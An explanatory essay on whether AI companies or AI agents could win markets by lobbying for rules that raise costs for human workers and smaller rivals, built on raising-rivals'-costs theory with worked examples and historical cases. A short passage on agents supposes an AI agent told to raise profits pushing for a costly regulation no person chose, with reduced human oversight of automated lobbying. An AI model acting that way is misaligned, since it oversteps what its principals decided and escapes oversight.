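# Could AI developers or AI agents win markets by raising the regulatory costs of human labor and smaller rivals?

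## What does it mean to raise a rival's costs through regulation?

Raising rivals' costs is a strategy in which a firm gains profit or market share by making its competitors' production more expensive, rather than making its own cheaper. A firm can do this through regulation because a rule that raises every firm's costs can still favor the firm whose costs rise least.

In a hypothetical example, a state worried about errors in small companies' accounts requires every human bookkeeper to spend two extra paid hours a month reviewing each client's books. For a bookkeeper who costs $40 an hour and needs eight hours a month per client, the rule raises the monthly cost per client from $320 to $400. An AI bookkeeping service runs the same review in software, which raises its cost from $150 to $152. The $78 difference between the two increases is the cost asymmetry. If human bookkeepers do most of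 the work and charge roughly what they cost, the market price rises from $320 to $400. Without improving its product, the AI service can raise its price by the same $80 and earn $78 more per client, or keep its price and take clients from human bookkeepers.

### Raising costs compared with cutting prices

The older theory of how a firm pushes competitors aside is predatory pricing. The firm sells below cost until its rivals leave, then raises its price to recover the loss. The AI service might charge $100 a month for work that costs it $150 until the human bookkeepers found other jobs. It might never recover the loss, because bookkeepers could return once the price went up.

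A firm that raises its rivals' costs avoids most of this. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) points out that a firm would rather face high-cost competitors than low-cost ones, even if none of them goes out of business. A rival with higher costs cuts back quickly, so the firm can raise its price or its sales straight away without financing a period of losses. It also doesn't need larger cash reserves than its rivals. In a price war the large firm loses money faster than the small one, whereas a mandatory product standard can shut rivals out while being "virtually costless to the predator". Cost increases are also often hard to reverse, which makes the strategy more credible than a price cut that the firm could quickly withdraw.

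*Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) lists lobbying legislatures and agencies among the ways to raise rivals' costs, alongside exclusive contracts, advertising wars and incompatible technologies. It also shows that even a firm with no power over the market price gains when other producers' higher costs push that price up. A small AI bookkeeping start-up could therefore profit from the review rule, just as a large company could.

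Customers do worse than in a price war, which temporarily lowers what they pay for bookkeeping. Rivals do not always lose. The whole trade can earn more if newcomers cannot enter, customers barely react to price, and the rule adds more to the cost of producing one more unit than to the average cost per unit. Salop and Scheffman concede that "predatory" is then the wrong word and that "collusive" may be more accurate.

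### Human labor and smaller developers as rivals

A company that sells AI competes with human labor as well as with other AI companies. An accounting firm, for example, can produce the same ledger with a bookkeeper or an AI subscription, and wages, payroll taxes and mandatory hours all affect which it buys. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) lists rules against substitutes among the favors that industries seek from the state. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, and building unions used building codes to oppose labor-saving materials. Workers as well as businesses have therefore long used regulation against their substitutes.

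Employers may need little encouragement to replace people. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms that automate well past the point that would be best for them as a group, because each one saves on wages while the lost spending of displaced workers hurts every firm. This happens in the model without any rule against labor. A rule that made labor more expensive would presumably add to the pressure to automate.

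Regulation hurts smaller AI developers mostly through compliance cost, the money spent learning, meeting and documenting a rule. Much of this cost is the same whatever a company's size. A safety report that costs $1 million to prepare takes 1% of revenue at a developer with $100 million in revenue and 50% at one with $2 million, unless the law has a size threshold that exempts the smaller company. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that large firms can afford compliance teams, while small ones must pay consultants or build the expertise from scratch. It describes this disadvantage to small firms as unintentional.

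Raising smaller rivals' costs can conflict with raising the cost of human labor. A licensing regime for AI models may burden small developers, but it also makes AI more expensive relative to human bookkeepers. A rule that makes human bookkeepers more expensive helps every AI developer, including the small ones a large developer might want to drive out. Because the whole industry would benefit, each company has a reason to let another pay for the lobbying. Stigler called this the free-rider problem and guessed, without claiming to have a theory, that concentrated industries overcome it more easily.

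### Developers, deployers and AI agents

Whether a company gains from lobbying for such a rule also depends on whether it develops AI or deploys it. An AI developer builds models and sells access to them, so it gains whenever its customers buy more AI in place of labor. A deployer, meaning a business that uses AI to produce its own goods or services, may still employ people and so bear some of the rule's cost. An accounting firm with some AI and fifty human bookkeepers has to pay for the review rule for each bookkeeper, and it benefits only if its competitors rely on human labor more heavily than it does.

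Developers and deployers can be opponents over regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Among other outcomes, the experts feared a law that shifts requirements from the developers of general-purpose models to deployers. A developer that won such a law would be shifting costs to its own customers.

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Whatever it gains goes to the business that runs it, but its use complicates the question of intent. An agent instructed to increase profits might argue for a costly rule even though no person at the company had decided to seek one. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), written when such systems could do far less, warned that firms have an incentive to keep reducing human oversight of automated policy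 assessments and letters to regulators.

### Regulatory capture

Stigler argued more broadly that industries generally obtain regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. His reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry could ask the state for cash, but cash attracts newcomers who want a share, so established firms often prefer rules that keep newcomers out or hold back substitutes. In exchange, they provide votes and resources such as campaign contributions. People who lose from these rules seldom resist, because each loses a little and would have to spend time finding out about it.

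Stigler's best illustration is the truck weight limits that Texas and Louisiana set in the early 1930s. Trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, could carry only 7,000 pounds, while those that served only one could carry 14,000. Across the states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat. This statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that sparsely populated states would have both longer rail hauls and less danger from heavy trucks, which would explain the same pattern without any railroad influence. Stigler also acknowledged that regulation is sometimes "thrust upon" an industry.

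Scholars now call this regulatory capture, a phrase that Stigler's article never used. It means steering regulation toward the interests of an industry and away from those of the public. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss add the demanding condition that this must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*).

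Capture can also mean weaker rules. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried more about weak or absent AI regulation than about excessive rules that protect incumbents, and most did not think that industry had captured US policy at that point. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies that want heavier rules would be unlikely to make these arguments, though the count describes news coverage and does not measure how much capture occurs.

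### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants a costly rule rarely gets it by asking alone. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using an example from the American South. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The Baptists provide a public reason for the laws, and the bootleggers provide money. Regulators are happy too, because the rule is easy to administer.

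In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that bootleggers care about a rule's details. They want a ban on Sunday sales but would not benefit from a ban on Sunday drinking. His main example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers, even if it burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of high-sulfur coal, whose western competitors sold a cleaner fuel.

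In the bookkeeping case, a small-business association might campaign for fewer accounting errors, and the AI service might join it. The wording of the resulting rule would show whether it singled out human bookkeepers. A limit on errors would apply to software as well as people, but a requirement of two paid human hours would burden only people.

Commentators have applied the bootlegger-and-Baptist idea to AI companies. Reason, a libertarian magazine, described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a potential bootlegger when he called for AI regulation, but granted that his appeal might be altruistic ("who can know?"). The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors private governance of AI, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. It accepts that many of them are sincere but argues that the rules they win will still burden small firms.

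### Gain, intent and public merit

A rule raises three separate questions: whether a firm profits from it, whether the firm sought it, and whether it is good for the public. Evidence on one question does little to settle the others.

Yandle's account of the northern spotted owl shows how easily gain and intent can be confused. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging, and lumber prices rose sharply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, yet its first-quarter earnings rose 81% to $86.6 million. This is good evidence that the company gained. The evidence of intent is only suggestive: Weyerhaeuser employed biologists to look for owls on land it did not own.

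Even proof of a firm's intent would not show that it influenced the regulator. Cary Coglianese observes in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, published in The Regulatory Review, that anyone can see lobbying, but showing that it worked requires knowing what the regulator would have done without it. A match between a rule and an industry's wishes is also weak evidence of influence. Carpenter and Moss (2013) argue in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that few studies that find such a match can exclude other explanations, such as the industry and the public wanting the same thing.

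DuPont, the largest maker of the refrigerants and propellants known as CFCs, resisted most restrictions on them from the mid-1970s. In 1986 its own scientists concluded that growing production would seriously deplete the ozone layer, and the company came out for international limits. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that profit was also a motive. CFCs earned little by then, DuPont expected the substitutes to sell at five to ten times the price, and customers would not switch while the old chemicals were available. The substitutes eventually made more money than CFCs had, according to CNNMoney's *The ozone lesson* (2007). DuPont therefore gained from a rule, the Montreal Protocol, that it had sought at least partly for profit. The protocol has halted 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives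 and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that governments should look for more such coalitions of "the green and the greedy", whereas Yandle would see these coalitions as a warning sign.

A good rule can still damage competition. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022): large companies bear the expense of drug approval far more easily than small innovators do, and many smaller banks closed or were sold after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. Even in Salop and Scheffman's model, such a rule can raise or lower total welfare, because moving production from a high-cost rival to a lower-cost firm may save more in resources than customers lose through higher prices. If two hours of review caught enough errors to be worth $80 to the client, the bookkeeping rule would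 be a good one, however much the AI service profited from it.

### When the strategy could work

For the AI service to profit, the burden must fall unequally and rivals must be unable to avoid it. In *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, Krattenmaker and Salop (1986) turned the theory into a test for antitrust courts. The first step is to determine whether a firm's conduct "unavoidably and significantly" raises its competitors' costs. The burden would be avoidable, and no longer unequal, if the law let bookkeepers do the review with a $2 software tool of their own.

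The service also needs either influence over the rule's text or luck. Influence is expensive, and bookkeepers have votes and associations too. They could ask for a rule requiring a human to sign off on every AI-produced ledger, which would raise the service's costs instead of theirs.

The strategy also requires a market in which rivals' higher costs let the firm charge more than a competitive price, which is Krattenmaker and Salop's second question. A critic in *Regulation* (1987) thought that their approach "creates more problems than it solves", but the question is useful outside the courtroom as well. The next section gives the exact condition for profit, but roughly, the price cannot reach $400 if most clients would do their own books at $350, and it will hardly move if human bookkeepers already do only a small share of the work. Competition among AI services matters as much. A dozen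 services that could take on more clients would bid the price down toward their own cost of $152, and clients would keep most of the gain the lobbying was meant to capture.

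## When does a costly rule profit the firm that asks for it?

A costly rule profits a large firm when it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost. In the bookkeeping example, the price rose by $80 and the AI service's cost by $2, assuming that the price rose by the full amount of the human bookkeepers' extra cost. The price usually rises by less than that because some customers stop buying, and Salop and Scheffman's model gives the size of the difference.

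### The model

The market has one large firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of many small firms, which take that price as given. Four quantities describe it:

- *a* is the strictness of the rule.
- D(p) is the amount that buyers want at price p.
- S(p, a) is the amount that the fringe offers at price p under a rule of strictness *a*.
- C(x, a) is what it costs the large firm to produce x units under that rule.

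Salop and Scheffman let *a* stand for a regulation, a wage or the price of another input, and they assume that the large firm can choose the level of *a*. This is a strong assumption, and several of the objections below are directed at it.

Each fringe firm produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. A stricter rule raises that cost, so the fringe offers less at every price. The large firm serves the residual demand, D(p) − S(p, a), which grows as the rule tightens.

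Now suppose that the rule tightens slightly while the large firm keeps its output at x. The fringe cuts back, and buyers compete for what remains. The price has to rise until some buyers give up and the fringe restores some of its output. Writing Sₐ for the change in fringe supply per unit of strictness, and Dₚ and Sₚ for the changes in demand and fringe supply per dollar of price, the price rises by Sₐ/(Dₚ − Sₚ). Both parts of this fraction are negative, so the result is positive. Meanwhile the large firm's average cost rises by Cₐ/x. Its profit is its output times the gap between price and average cost, so the rule is profitable if

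Sₐ/(Dₚ − Sₚ) > Cₐ/x.

The left side is the upward shift in the firm's residual demand curve, and the right side is the upward shift in its average cost. When the condition holds, the firm profits at its old output and can do better still by changing it, so the condition is sufficient for a profit. It is not necessary, because, as Scheffman and Higgins point out in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, a rule can fail the test at the firm's old output and still profit the firm at a different one.

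### A worked example

Suppose a rule adds a dollars to the unit cost of the small firms, called the fringe, and ka dollars to the large firm's. If k is 0.1, a rule that adds $10 to a small firm's unit cost adds $1 to the large firm's. At price p, demand is 100 − p and the fringe supplies p − 20 − a, while the large firm's unit cost is 20 + ka. Subtracting fringe supply from demand gives the large firm a residual demand of 120 + a − 2p.

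Without the rule, the large firm's profit is (p − 20)(120 − 2p), which is highest at a price of $40. The firm sells 40 units, makes $20 on each and earns $800. The fringe sells another 20 units.

Then a rule takes effect with a = 10 and k = 0.1. If the large firm kept selling 40 units, the price would rise to $45 and its unit cost to $21, for a profit of $960. It earns slightly more, $968, by charging $43 and selling 44 units.

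If the large firm keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by $5, half of the $10 that the rule adds to the fringe's unit cost. The large firm therefore gains if k is below 0.5 and loses if it is above. At exactly 0.5, its own unit cost also rises by $5, so it still earns $800. A rule that added $10 to every firm's unit cost would cut the large firm's profit to $612.50.

| Rule | Price | Large firm's sales | Large firm's profit | Fringe sales | Fringe profit | Buyers' surplus |
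|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | 40 | $800 | 20 | $200 | $1,800 |
| a = 10, k = 0.1 | $43 | 44 | $968 | 13 | $84.50 | $1,624.50 |
| a = 10, k = 0.3 | $44 | 42 | $882 | 14 | $98 | $1,568 |
| a = 10, k = 0.5 | $45 | 40 | $800 | 15 | $112.50 | $1,512.50 |
| a = 10, k = 1 | $47.50 | 35 | $612.50 | 17.5 | $153.13 | $1,378.13 |

When k is 0.1, the fringe's price rises by $3 and its unit cost by $10, so it loses more than a third of its sales and more than half of its profit before any fixed costs. It loses less when the large firm carries more of the burden, because the large firm then charges more.

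Buyers pay $3 more per unit and buy 57 units instead of 60. Their surplus, the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay, falls by $175.50. The large firm gains $168 and the fringe loses $115.50, so everyone together is $123 worse off. This total leaves out any good the rule does.

### What makes a profit likelier

Salop and Scheffman say the condition is more likely to hold when the rule cuts fringe supply sharply, when it adds little to the large firm's average cost, and when neither buyers nor the fringe respond much to price.

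Whether the large firm prefers a responsive fringe depends on the kind of rule. If a rule takes a fixed number of units off the market, the large firm prefers an unresponsive fringe, which won't make up the shortfall when the price rises. But if a rule adds a fixed dollar amount to the cost of each unit, the large firm prefers a responsive fringe, which will cut back further. In the example, a fringe that supplied 3(p − 20 − a) would let the large firm gain at any k below 0.75. Scheffman and Higgins describe the extreme case, in which rivals' supply is so elastic that the price rises by the full increase in their costs.

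Market share matters as well. Let ε be the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, let η be the percentage by which fringe supply grows, and let s be the fringe's share of sales. For a small change in the rule, the price then rises by this fraction of the fringe's extra cost:

1/(1 + ε/(sη)).

In the example, ε is 2/3, η is 2 and s is 1/3, so the fraction is one half. If the fringe made only a tenth of the sales and nothing else changed, the fraction would be about 0.23. A company that already has most of a market therefore has less to gain from burdening its remaining rivals.

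The rule also has to raise costs for the rivals whose costs set the market price. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), who apply the model to regulation in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, explain that the price depends on the highest-cost producers whom buyers still need. Suppose that some bookkeepers can break even at $60 and others only at $100, and that clients need both groups, so the price is $100. A rule that adds $20 to the cheaper group's costs takes $20 from each of them but doesn't change the price, so the AI service gains nothing. If the rule falls on the more expensive group instead, the price can rise towards $120.

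Salop and colleagues also find that an industry of small competing firms can profit from a rule that raises only its own costs. This happens when the rule adds more to the cost of the last units produced than to average cost. Each firm then produces less, as it would in a cartel, and the price rises by more than average cost does. A dominant firm cannot profit this way because it already limits output to the most profitable level.

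### When the cost is the same for everyone

Some regulatory costs, such as the cost of a safety report, are fixed, meaning they do not depend on how much a company sells. A fixed cost does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it affects the price only if it drives a competitor out or keeps one from entering. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that a firm can profit from driving a competitor out even if its own fixed cost rises just as much.

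In their model, several identical firms compete, and one of them can raise every firm's fixed cost before they all choose how much to produce. A firm that leaves the market avoids the cost. Suppose, for example, that the price in dollars is 140 minus total output, each unit costs $20 to make, and firms choose their outputs at the same time. Before fixed costs, a monopolist would earn $3,600, two firms would earn $1,600 each, and three would earn $900 each.

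With a fixed cost of $1,000, the market supports two firms, and each makes a profit of $600. A rule then raises the fixed cost to $1,600. Two firms would now only break even, and Hviid and Olczak assume that a firm that only breaks even leaves the market. The remaining firm earns $3,600 − $1,600 = $2,000, more than three times its earlier profit, even though its fixed cost has risen by 60%. The price rises from $60 to $80.

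The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let π(n) be each firm's profit before fixed costs when there are n firms. If the market has room for only n firms, another firm could not cover its fixed cost, so each existing firm earns at most π(n) − π(n + 1) after fixed costs. A rule that raises the fixed cost just enough to drive one firm out leaves each survivor with π(n − 1) − π(n). The second amount is larger whenever profit per firm is convex in the number of firms, which means that each departure adds more to the survivors' profits than the one before it. Hviid and Olczak find that this holds in most standard models of competition among a few firms.

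The paper argues that even if the two firms are identical, the rival should be the one to leave, because asking for the rule sends a signal. A firm that planned to quit would have had no reason to raise the fixed cost first, so its rival should conclude that it means to stay. That is a lot to assume about the rival. A start-up with patient investors might doubt the signal and stay too, and then neither firm would make a profit. The argument is more convincing if one firm is already much larger or has committed itself to a high output.

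A costly rule can drive out the more efficient firm. In the same market, if the asking firm's unit cost were $25 and its rival's $15, the asking firm could still profit from a fixed cost high enough to exclude the rival. If the gap were wider, the fixed cost needed to exclude the rival could exceed what a monopoly would be worth to the asking firm.

A fixed cost that a firm has already paid and cannot recover gives it no reason to leave the market, because leaving would not save the money. A license fee paid last year therefore cannot drive a company out, though the recurring cost of a yearly audit can. The fee can still deter a newcomer that has yet to pay it.

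A company's willingness to bear a rule's costs is therefore poor evidence of public spirit. Hviid and Olczak warn regulators that firms may argue for a rule that seems to hurt them because it will leave them with fewer competitors. They also think incumbents may have little desire to remove red tape and some reason to ask for more.

### Effects that can go either way

When the large firm profits, the price and welfare can each rise or fall, and rivals can gain or lose. Salop and Scheffman prove this for a firm with power over the price.

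The price falls if the rule makes small firms' supply much more responsive to price. Suppose demand is 100 − p and the large firm's unit cost is $20, as before, but small firms have 20 units they will sell at any price. The large firm charges $50 and earns $900. A rule then raises the small firms' costs so that they supply only p − 32, up to the same 20 units. A price cut by the large firm now reduces its rivals' supply as well as attracting buyers. The large firm therefore cuts its price to $43, sells 46 units and earns $1,058. Buyers are better off, and the small firms' sales fall to 11 units. Salop and colleagues call a price cut possible but unlikely.

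Rivals can also sell more after a rule than before it. Suppose that small firms would supply any amount at $25. The large firm then has to charge just under $25 to keep them out, and earns about $375. If a rule makes each additional unit cost the small firms more, so that they supply only p − 25 units at price p, the large firm can raise its price to $41.25 and earn about $903. The small firms, which had been selling nothing, now sell 16.25 units at a profit. They would have no reason to oppose the rule, since they and the large firm would both gain at buyers' expense.

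Total welfare could rise or fall, because production may move to a firm with lower costs. But Salop and Scheffman conclude that buyers lose if the price rises, and that total welfare falls if the large firm does not expand its output. Neither conclusion counts the benefits the rule was meant to bring.

Some critics, including Liebeler in *Exclusion and Efficiency*, think the theory focuses on the wrong question. Liebeler argues that higher costs for rivals and higher prices do not in themselves show harm, because every property right produces them. For example, a grower who fences an orange grove raises the costs of a neighbor who had been taking the fruit. He thinks the useful question is whose costs should rise, and that the answer depends on which arrangement leaves society richer. His objection is about whether a rule is desirable, and it does not affect the calculation of who profits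 from it.

### Paying for influence

In the model, the large firm gets its rule for free. In practice it would have to lobby for the rule, and its rivals could lobby against it. Boudreaux's *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock* (1990) makes a similar objection to the version of the theory in which a firm pays suppliers not to sell to its rivals. If the firm offers suppliers $50 a unit, its rivals can offer $51, and the bidding continues until the winner earns "nothing more than normal profits". By the same logic, firms competing over a regulation would spend the gain from it on lobbying fees and campaign contributions.

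Salop and colleagues had already modeled such a contest. In the version that interests them most, a rule passes only if the large firm gains more from it than its rivals lose, since it can then outbid them. In their example with k = 0.1, the large firm gains $168 and the fringe loses $115.50, so the rule passes. If the firm has to spend as much as the fringe would have, it keeps $52.50. With k = 0.3, the firm gains $82 and the fringe loses $102, so the fringe can block the rule. The fringe's opposition lowers the highest burden the large firm can accept from half of the fringe's burden to about a quarter of it.

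Buyers would change the outcome if they took part, because they lose $175.50 when k is 0.1, more than the large firm gains. The model leaves them out on the assumption that they cannot organize. Krattenmaker and Salop likewise argue that buyers will not contribute to their suppliers' defense, because each would rather let others pay. Boudreaux answers that equally efficient rivals can defend themselves without help. That may be true in his example of orange juice makers bidding for oranges, but the rivals in the worked example have less at stake than the firm they oppose.

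Small rivals have trouble organizing too. If a hundred of them shared the $115.50 loss, each would lose about $1.16 and would be tempted to leave the lobbying to the others. The large firm would keep its whole gain. In *The Politics of Unregulation*, Kahn describes the general claim of public choice theory (the application of economics to politics) that small groups of beneficiaries lobby more effectively than the larger groups who pay. A rule's supporters face the same free-rider problem when many of them would share the gain, as AI developers would from a rule against human labor.

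Influence can also cost less than these sums suggest. Rivals who expect to lose may not fight, and then the large firm pays only for a credible threat to outspend them. Remarks published by the Justice Department use the phrase "cheap exclusion" for conduct that costs the firm little or carries little risk for it. A few pages of comments to an agency on a draft rule would presumably qualify, though they might achieve little.

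Rivals' opposition affects which rule a firm asks for, as well as whether the firm gets it. Salop and colleagues compare a rule that gives the firm 100 and costs its rivals 80 with one that gives it 90 and costs them 50. A firm that can win by threat alone prefers the first, but one that must match its rivals' spending prefers the second, which leaves it 40 instead of 20. Such a firm would look for rules that raise the price without costing existing rivals much. It might even accept a higher unit cost for itself if this committed it to a high price and so reduced its smaller rivals' opposition.

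### Newcomers and adaptation

Higher prices attract new competitors, and some of them may find a cheap way to comply. In the worked example, the fringe would sell 10 fewer units under the rule if the price stayed at $40. If newcomers who can comply cheaply make those 10 sales, the large firm still sells 40 units at $40. But its unit cost is now $21, so the rule it lobbied for cuts its profit from $800 to $760.

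Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that their model does not include countermoves by smaller rivals. They think such responses have limited scope but can restrain the large firm in some cases. For instance, existing rivals might merge to share a rule's fixed cost.

A firm can try to keep newcomers out by aiming the rule at them. Salop and colleagues call this a "better buy" than burdening established rivals. A company that has not yet built anything has no investment to protect, so it will spend less on fighting the rule. Yet keeping it out of the market holds the price up as effectively as cutting an existing rival's output.

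A costly rule profits the firm that asks for it only if it raises newcomers' costs by more than the firm's own. A rule against human bookkeepers would not keep out new AI services, so an AI service that won such a rule would also need one that burdened small developers, or some other advantage over them.

### Doubts about how often it happens

Many economists accept the logic of raising rivals' costs but doubt its practical importance. Coate and Kleit tested the theory against two well-known antitrust cases and found that the facts did not fit. They concluded that the strategy can work in theory but that its practical uses are "extremely limited".

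Scheffman, one of the theory's creators, recalls a similar case in his article with Higgins. He began working on the theory when the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the large oil companies. Its staff suspected them of overbuying crude oil to squeeze independent gasoline sellers, and the companies' internal documents showed plenty of worry about the independents. But the independents' market share was growing, largely because the oil companies were selling them more gasoline. Hostile intentions and a workable theory were not enough to show that any squeeze had taken place.

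Scheffman and Higgins see no convincing evidence that private methods of raising rivals' costs have been a significant problem. They make an exception for firms that use government or the courts to exclude competitors, the only category they think deserves more attention from antitrust enforcers. Economists still use the theory for other purposes. In *Is There a Better Approach to Vertical Merger Analysis?*, Majure and Sfekas (2025) describe the theory's models as standard tools for judging mergers between suppliers and their customers, but they blame some of the US government's recent court defeats on too much focus on technical details.

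Salop and colleagues suggest using the profit condition as a filter when explaining regulation. If a rule could not plausibly have raised rivals' costs and brought the firm a profit, then seeking such profit does not explain why the rule exists. A rule that passes the filter may still exist for another reason, such as a real market failure. In 1984, they found very little empirical work that could tell these explanations apart.

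## Does an AI firm gain when human labor becomes more expensive?

A business that uses AI gains from more expensive labor if it needs less labor than the competitors whose costs set the market price. A company that sells AI to other businesses has less reason to expect a gain, because many of its customers employ people. When wages rise, those customers buy more AI for each unit they produce but sell fewer units.

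### The Pennington coal case

The closest precedent is coal mining. After the Second World War, American mines dug more coal than they could sell, while railroads and households switched to diesel and oil. The United Mine Workers wanted to cut production with a three-day week. The large coal companies objected because shorter weeks reduced their profits, but they shared the union's worry about small, nonunion mines. In 1950 the two sides signed a national wage agreement, and their disputes died down.

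Phillips Brothers, a small partnership that mined coal in Tennessee, claimed that this peace harmed it. When the union's welfare fund sued the partnership for $55,982.62 in unpaid royalties, the partners, including James Pennington, accused the union and the large companies of conspiring to drive small mines out of business. A federal appeals decision, *Lewis v. Pennington* (1968), summarizes the alleged bargain. The union would stop trying to control working hours, accept mechanization and help pay for it. In return, wages would rise as machines made miners more productive. Small companies would have to pay the same wages whether or not they had machines.

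Besides wages, the alleged plan described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) included refusals to lease coal land to nonunion mines, a campaign of price cuts, and a successful request to the secretary of labor for a high minimum wage at mines that sold to the government. The union's side of the bargain led to job losses. According to an earlier appeals decision, *Pennington v. United Mine Workers of America*, the small mines alleged that union membership had fallen from 500,000 to 150,000 as a result.

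The economist Oliver Williamson analyzed the case in 1968. *A strategic approach to wage rates as barrier to entry* restates his argument that a newcomer is likely to use more labor per ton than an established, mechanized company, so a wage increase that applies to every mine raises the newcomer's costs more.

Whether the mechanized company also profits depends on how much the price of coal rises. Suppose that a small mine needs one hour of labor per ton, a mechanized mine needs 0.4 hours, and the price rises by half of the small mine's extra cost. A wage increase of $1 an hour then raises the price by $0.50 a ton and the mechanized mine's cost by $0.40, so the mechanized mine earns $0.10 more per ton. A mine that needed 0.6 hours would earn $0.10 less per ton. Because coal buyers could switch to oil, the price may have risen by less than half of the extra cost, in which case only the most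 mechanized mines would have gained.

Unlike wages, the royalties depended on how many tons of coal a mine produced, not how many miners it employed. A higher royalty therefore added the same amount to the cost per ton at mechanized and small mines, and gave the mechanized mines no advantage.

Salop and Scheffman note that part of what employers lose through a higher wage goes to union members, so that part is not a loss to society. But the money that companies and unions spend to win the increase can be a social loss.

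The strategy is easier when firms use different technologies, but it doesn't require this. *A strategic approach to wage rates as barrier to entry* finds that high wages can keep newcomers out even if they produce in the same way as established firms. This resembles the earlier result that a firm can profit from a fixed cost that it and its rivals bear equally.

The small mines failed to prove their case. A jury sided with Phillips Brothers at first, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial in 1965, partly because the judge had let the jury treat lobbying for the minimum wage as part of an illegal conspiracy. After a retrial of about four weeks, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee ruled for the union in *Lewis v. Pennington* (1966) because the mines had not supplied "clear proof" of a violation. The appeals court upheld the ruling in 1968.

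Another small producer, South-East Coal Company, did better with a similar accusation. The jury in *South-East Coal Company v. Consolidation Coal Company*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided in 1970, found against both the union and Consolidation, the country's largest coal producer. It awarded $2,410,452, which antitrust law tripled to $7,231,356.

Williamson thought the Pennington evidence did show intent. He also concluded that the high wages discouraged small mines from opening and forced some to close, but did not create a monopoly. This account of his findings comes from an early version of Hviid and Olczak's paper, which wrongly describes Pennington as the large firm. Mine closures alone would be weak evidence that the wages harmed small mines, because the shift to oil would have closed some of them anyway.

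### A business that uses AI

A company that deploys AI can be in the same position as the mechanized mine. Suppose two kinds of company process insurance claims. For each claim, a human-staffed company spends $30 on an hour of labor and $5 on everything else, for a total of $35. An AI-heavy company spends $3 on a tenth of an hour of labor and $20 on AI and other costs, for a total of $23. If competition among human-staffed companies keeps the price at $35, the AI-heavy company earns $12 a claim.

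A new rule then adds $6 to the cost of each hour of work, perhaps through a payroll tax. The human-staffed company's cost rises to $41 and the AI-heavy company's to $23.60. If the price rises with the human-staffed companies' cost, the AI-heavy company's margin grows from $12 to $17.40.

The table adds a company that uses half an hour of labor and $12 of AI and other inputs.

| Company | Hours per claim | Cost before the rule | Cost after | Margin before | Margin after |
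|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-staffed | 1 | $35 | $41 | $0 | $0 |
| Mixed | 0.5 | $27 | $30 | $8 | $11 |
| AI-heavy | 0.1 | $23 | $23.60 | $12 | $17.40 |

The mixed company also gains, although it uses five times as much labor per claim as the AI-heavy one. Any company gains if it uses less labor than the companies that set the price. A company that needed 1.2 hours per claim would lose $1.20.

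The AI-heavy company gains as long as the price rises by more than $0.60 a claim, a tenth of the human-staffed companies' extra $6 cost. If the price rose by $3, half of that extra cost, the AI-heavy company would gain $2.40 a claim. Customers may buy less at the higher price, but the human-staffed companies would lose those sales as long as customers still needed some of these companies.

The rule also gives competitors a stronger reason to adopt AI. Before the rule, a human-staffed company would save $12 a claim by switching to the AI-heavy method. It may have kept its staff because switching has a one-time cost, such as retraining people and rebuilding its software. If that cost works out at $15 a claim, the company has no reason to switch before the rule, but afterward it would save $17.40 a claim, so switching looks worthwhile. Once it has paid the one-time cost, it can profitably charge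 anything above $23.60 a claim.

If many competitors switched to AI, the price would fall, and the original AI-heavy company could end up worse off than before the rule. The developer that supplies the AI, however, would have more customers. Deployers and developers can therefore disagree about how large a burden on labor they want. An AI-heavy deployer would prefer one that raises competitors' costs without prompting them to switch to AI.

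### How long the rule matters

In the example, the AI-heavy company was cheaper both before and after the rule. The rule changes which company is cheaper only if their costs were already close. Suppose the AI-heavy company's cost had started at $38 instead of $23. The rule would raise it to $38.60 and raise the other company's cost from $35 to $41, so the AI-heavy company would become the cheaper producer.

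The rule makes the AI-heavy company the cheaper producer when its cost before the rule is between $35 and $40.40. Below $35, it is already cheaper. Above $40.40, the extra $0.60 raises its cost past $41, so it remains the more expensive producer.

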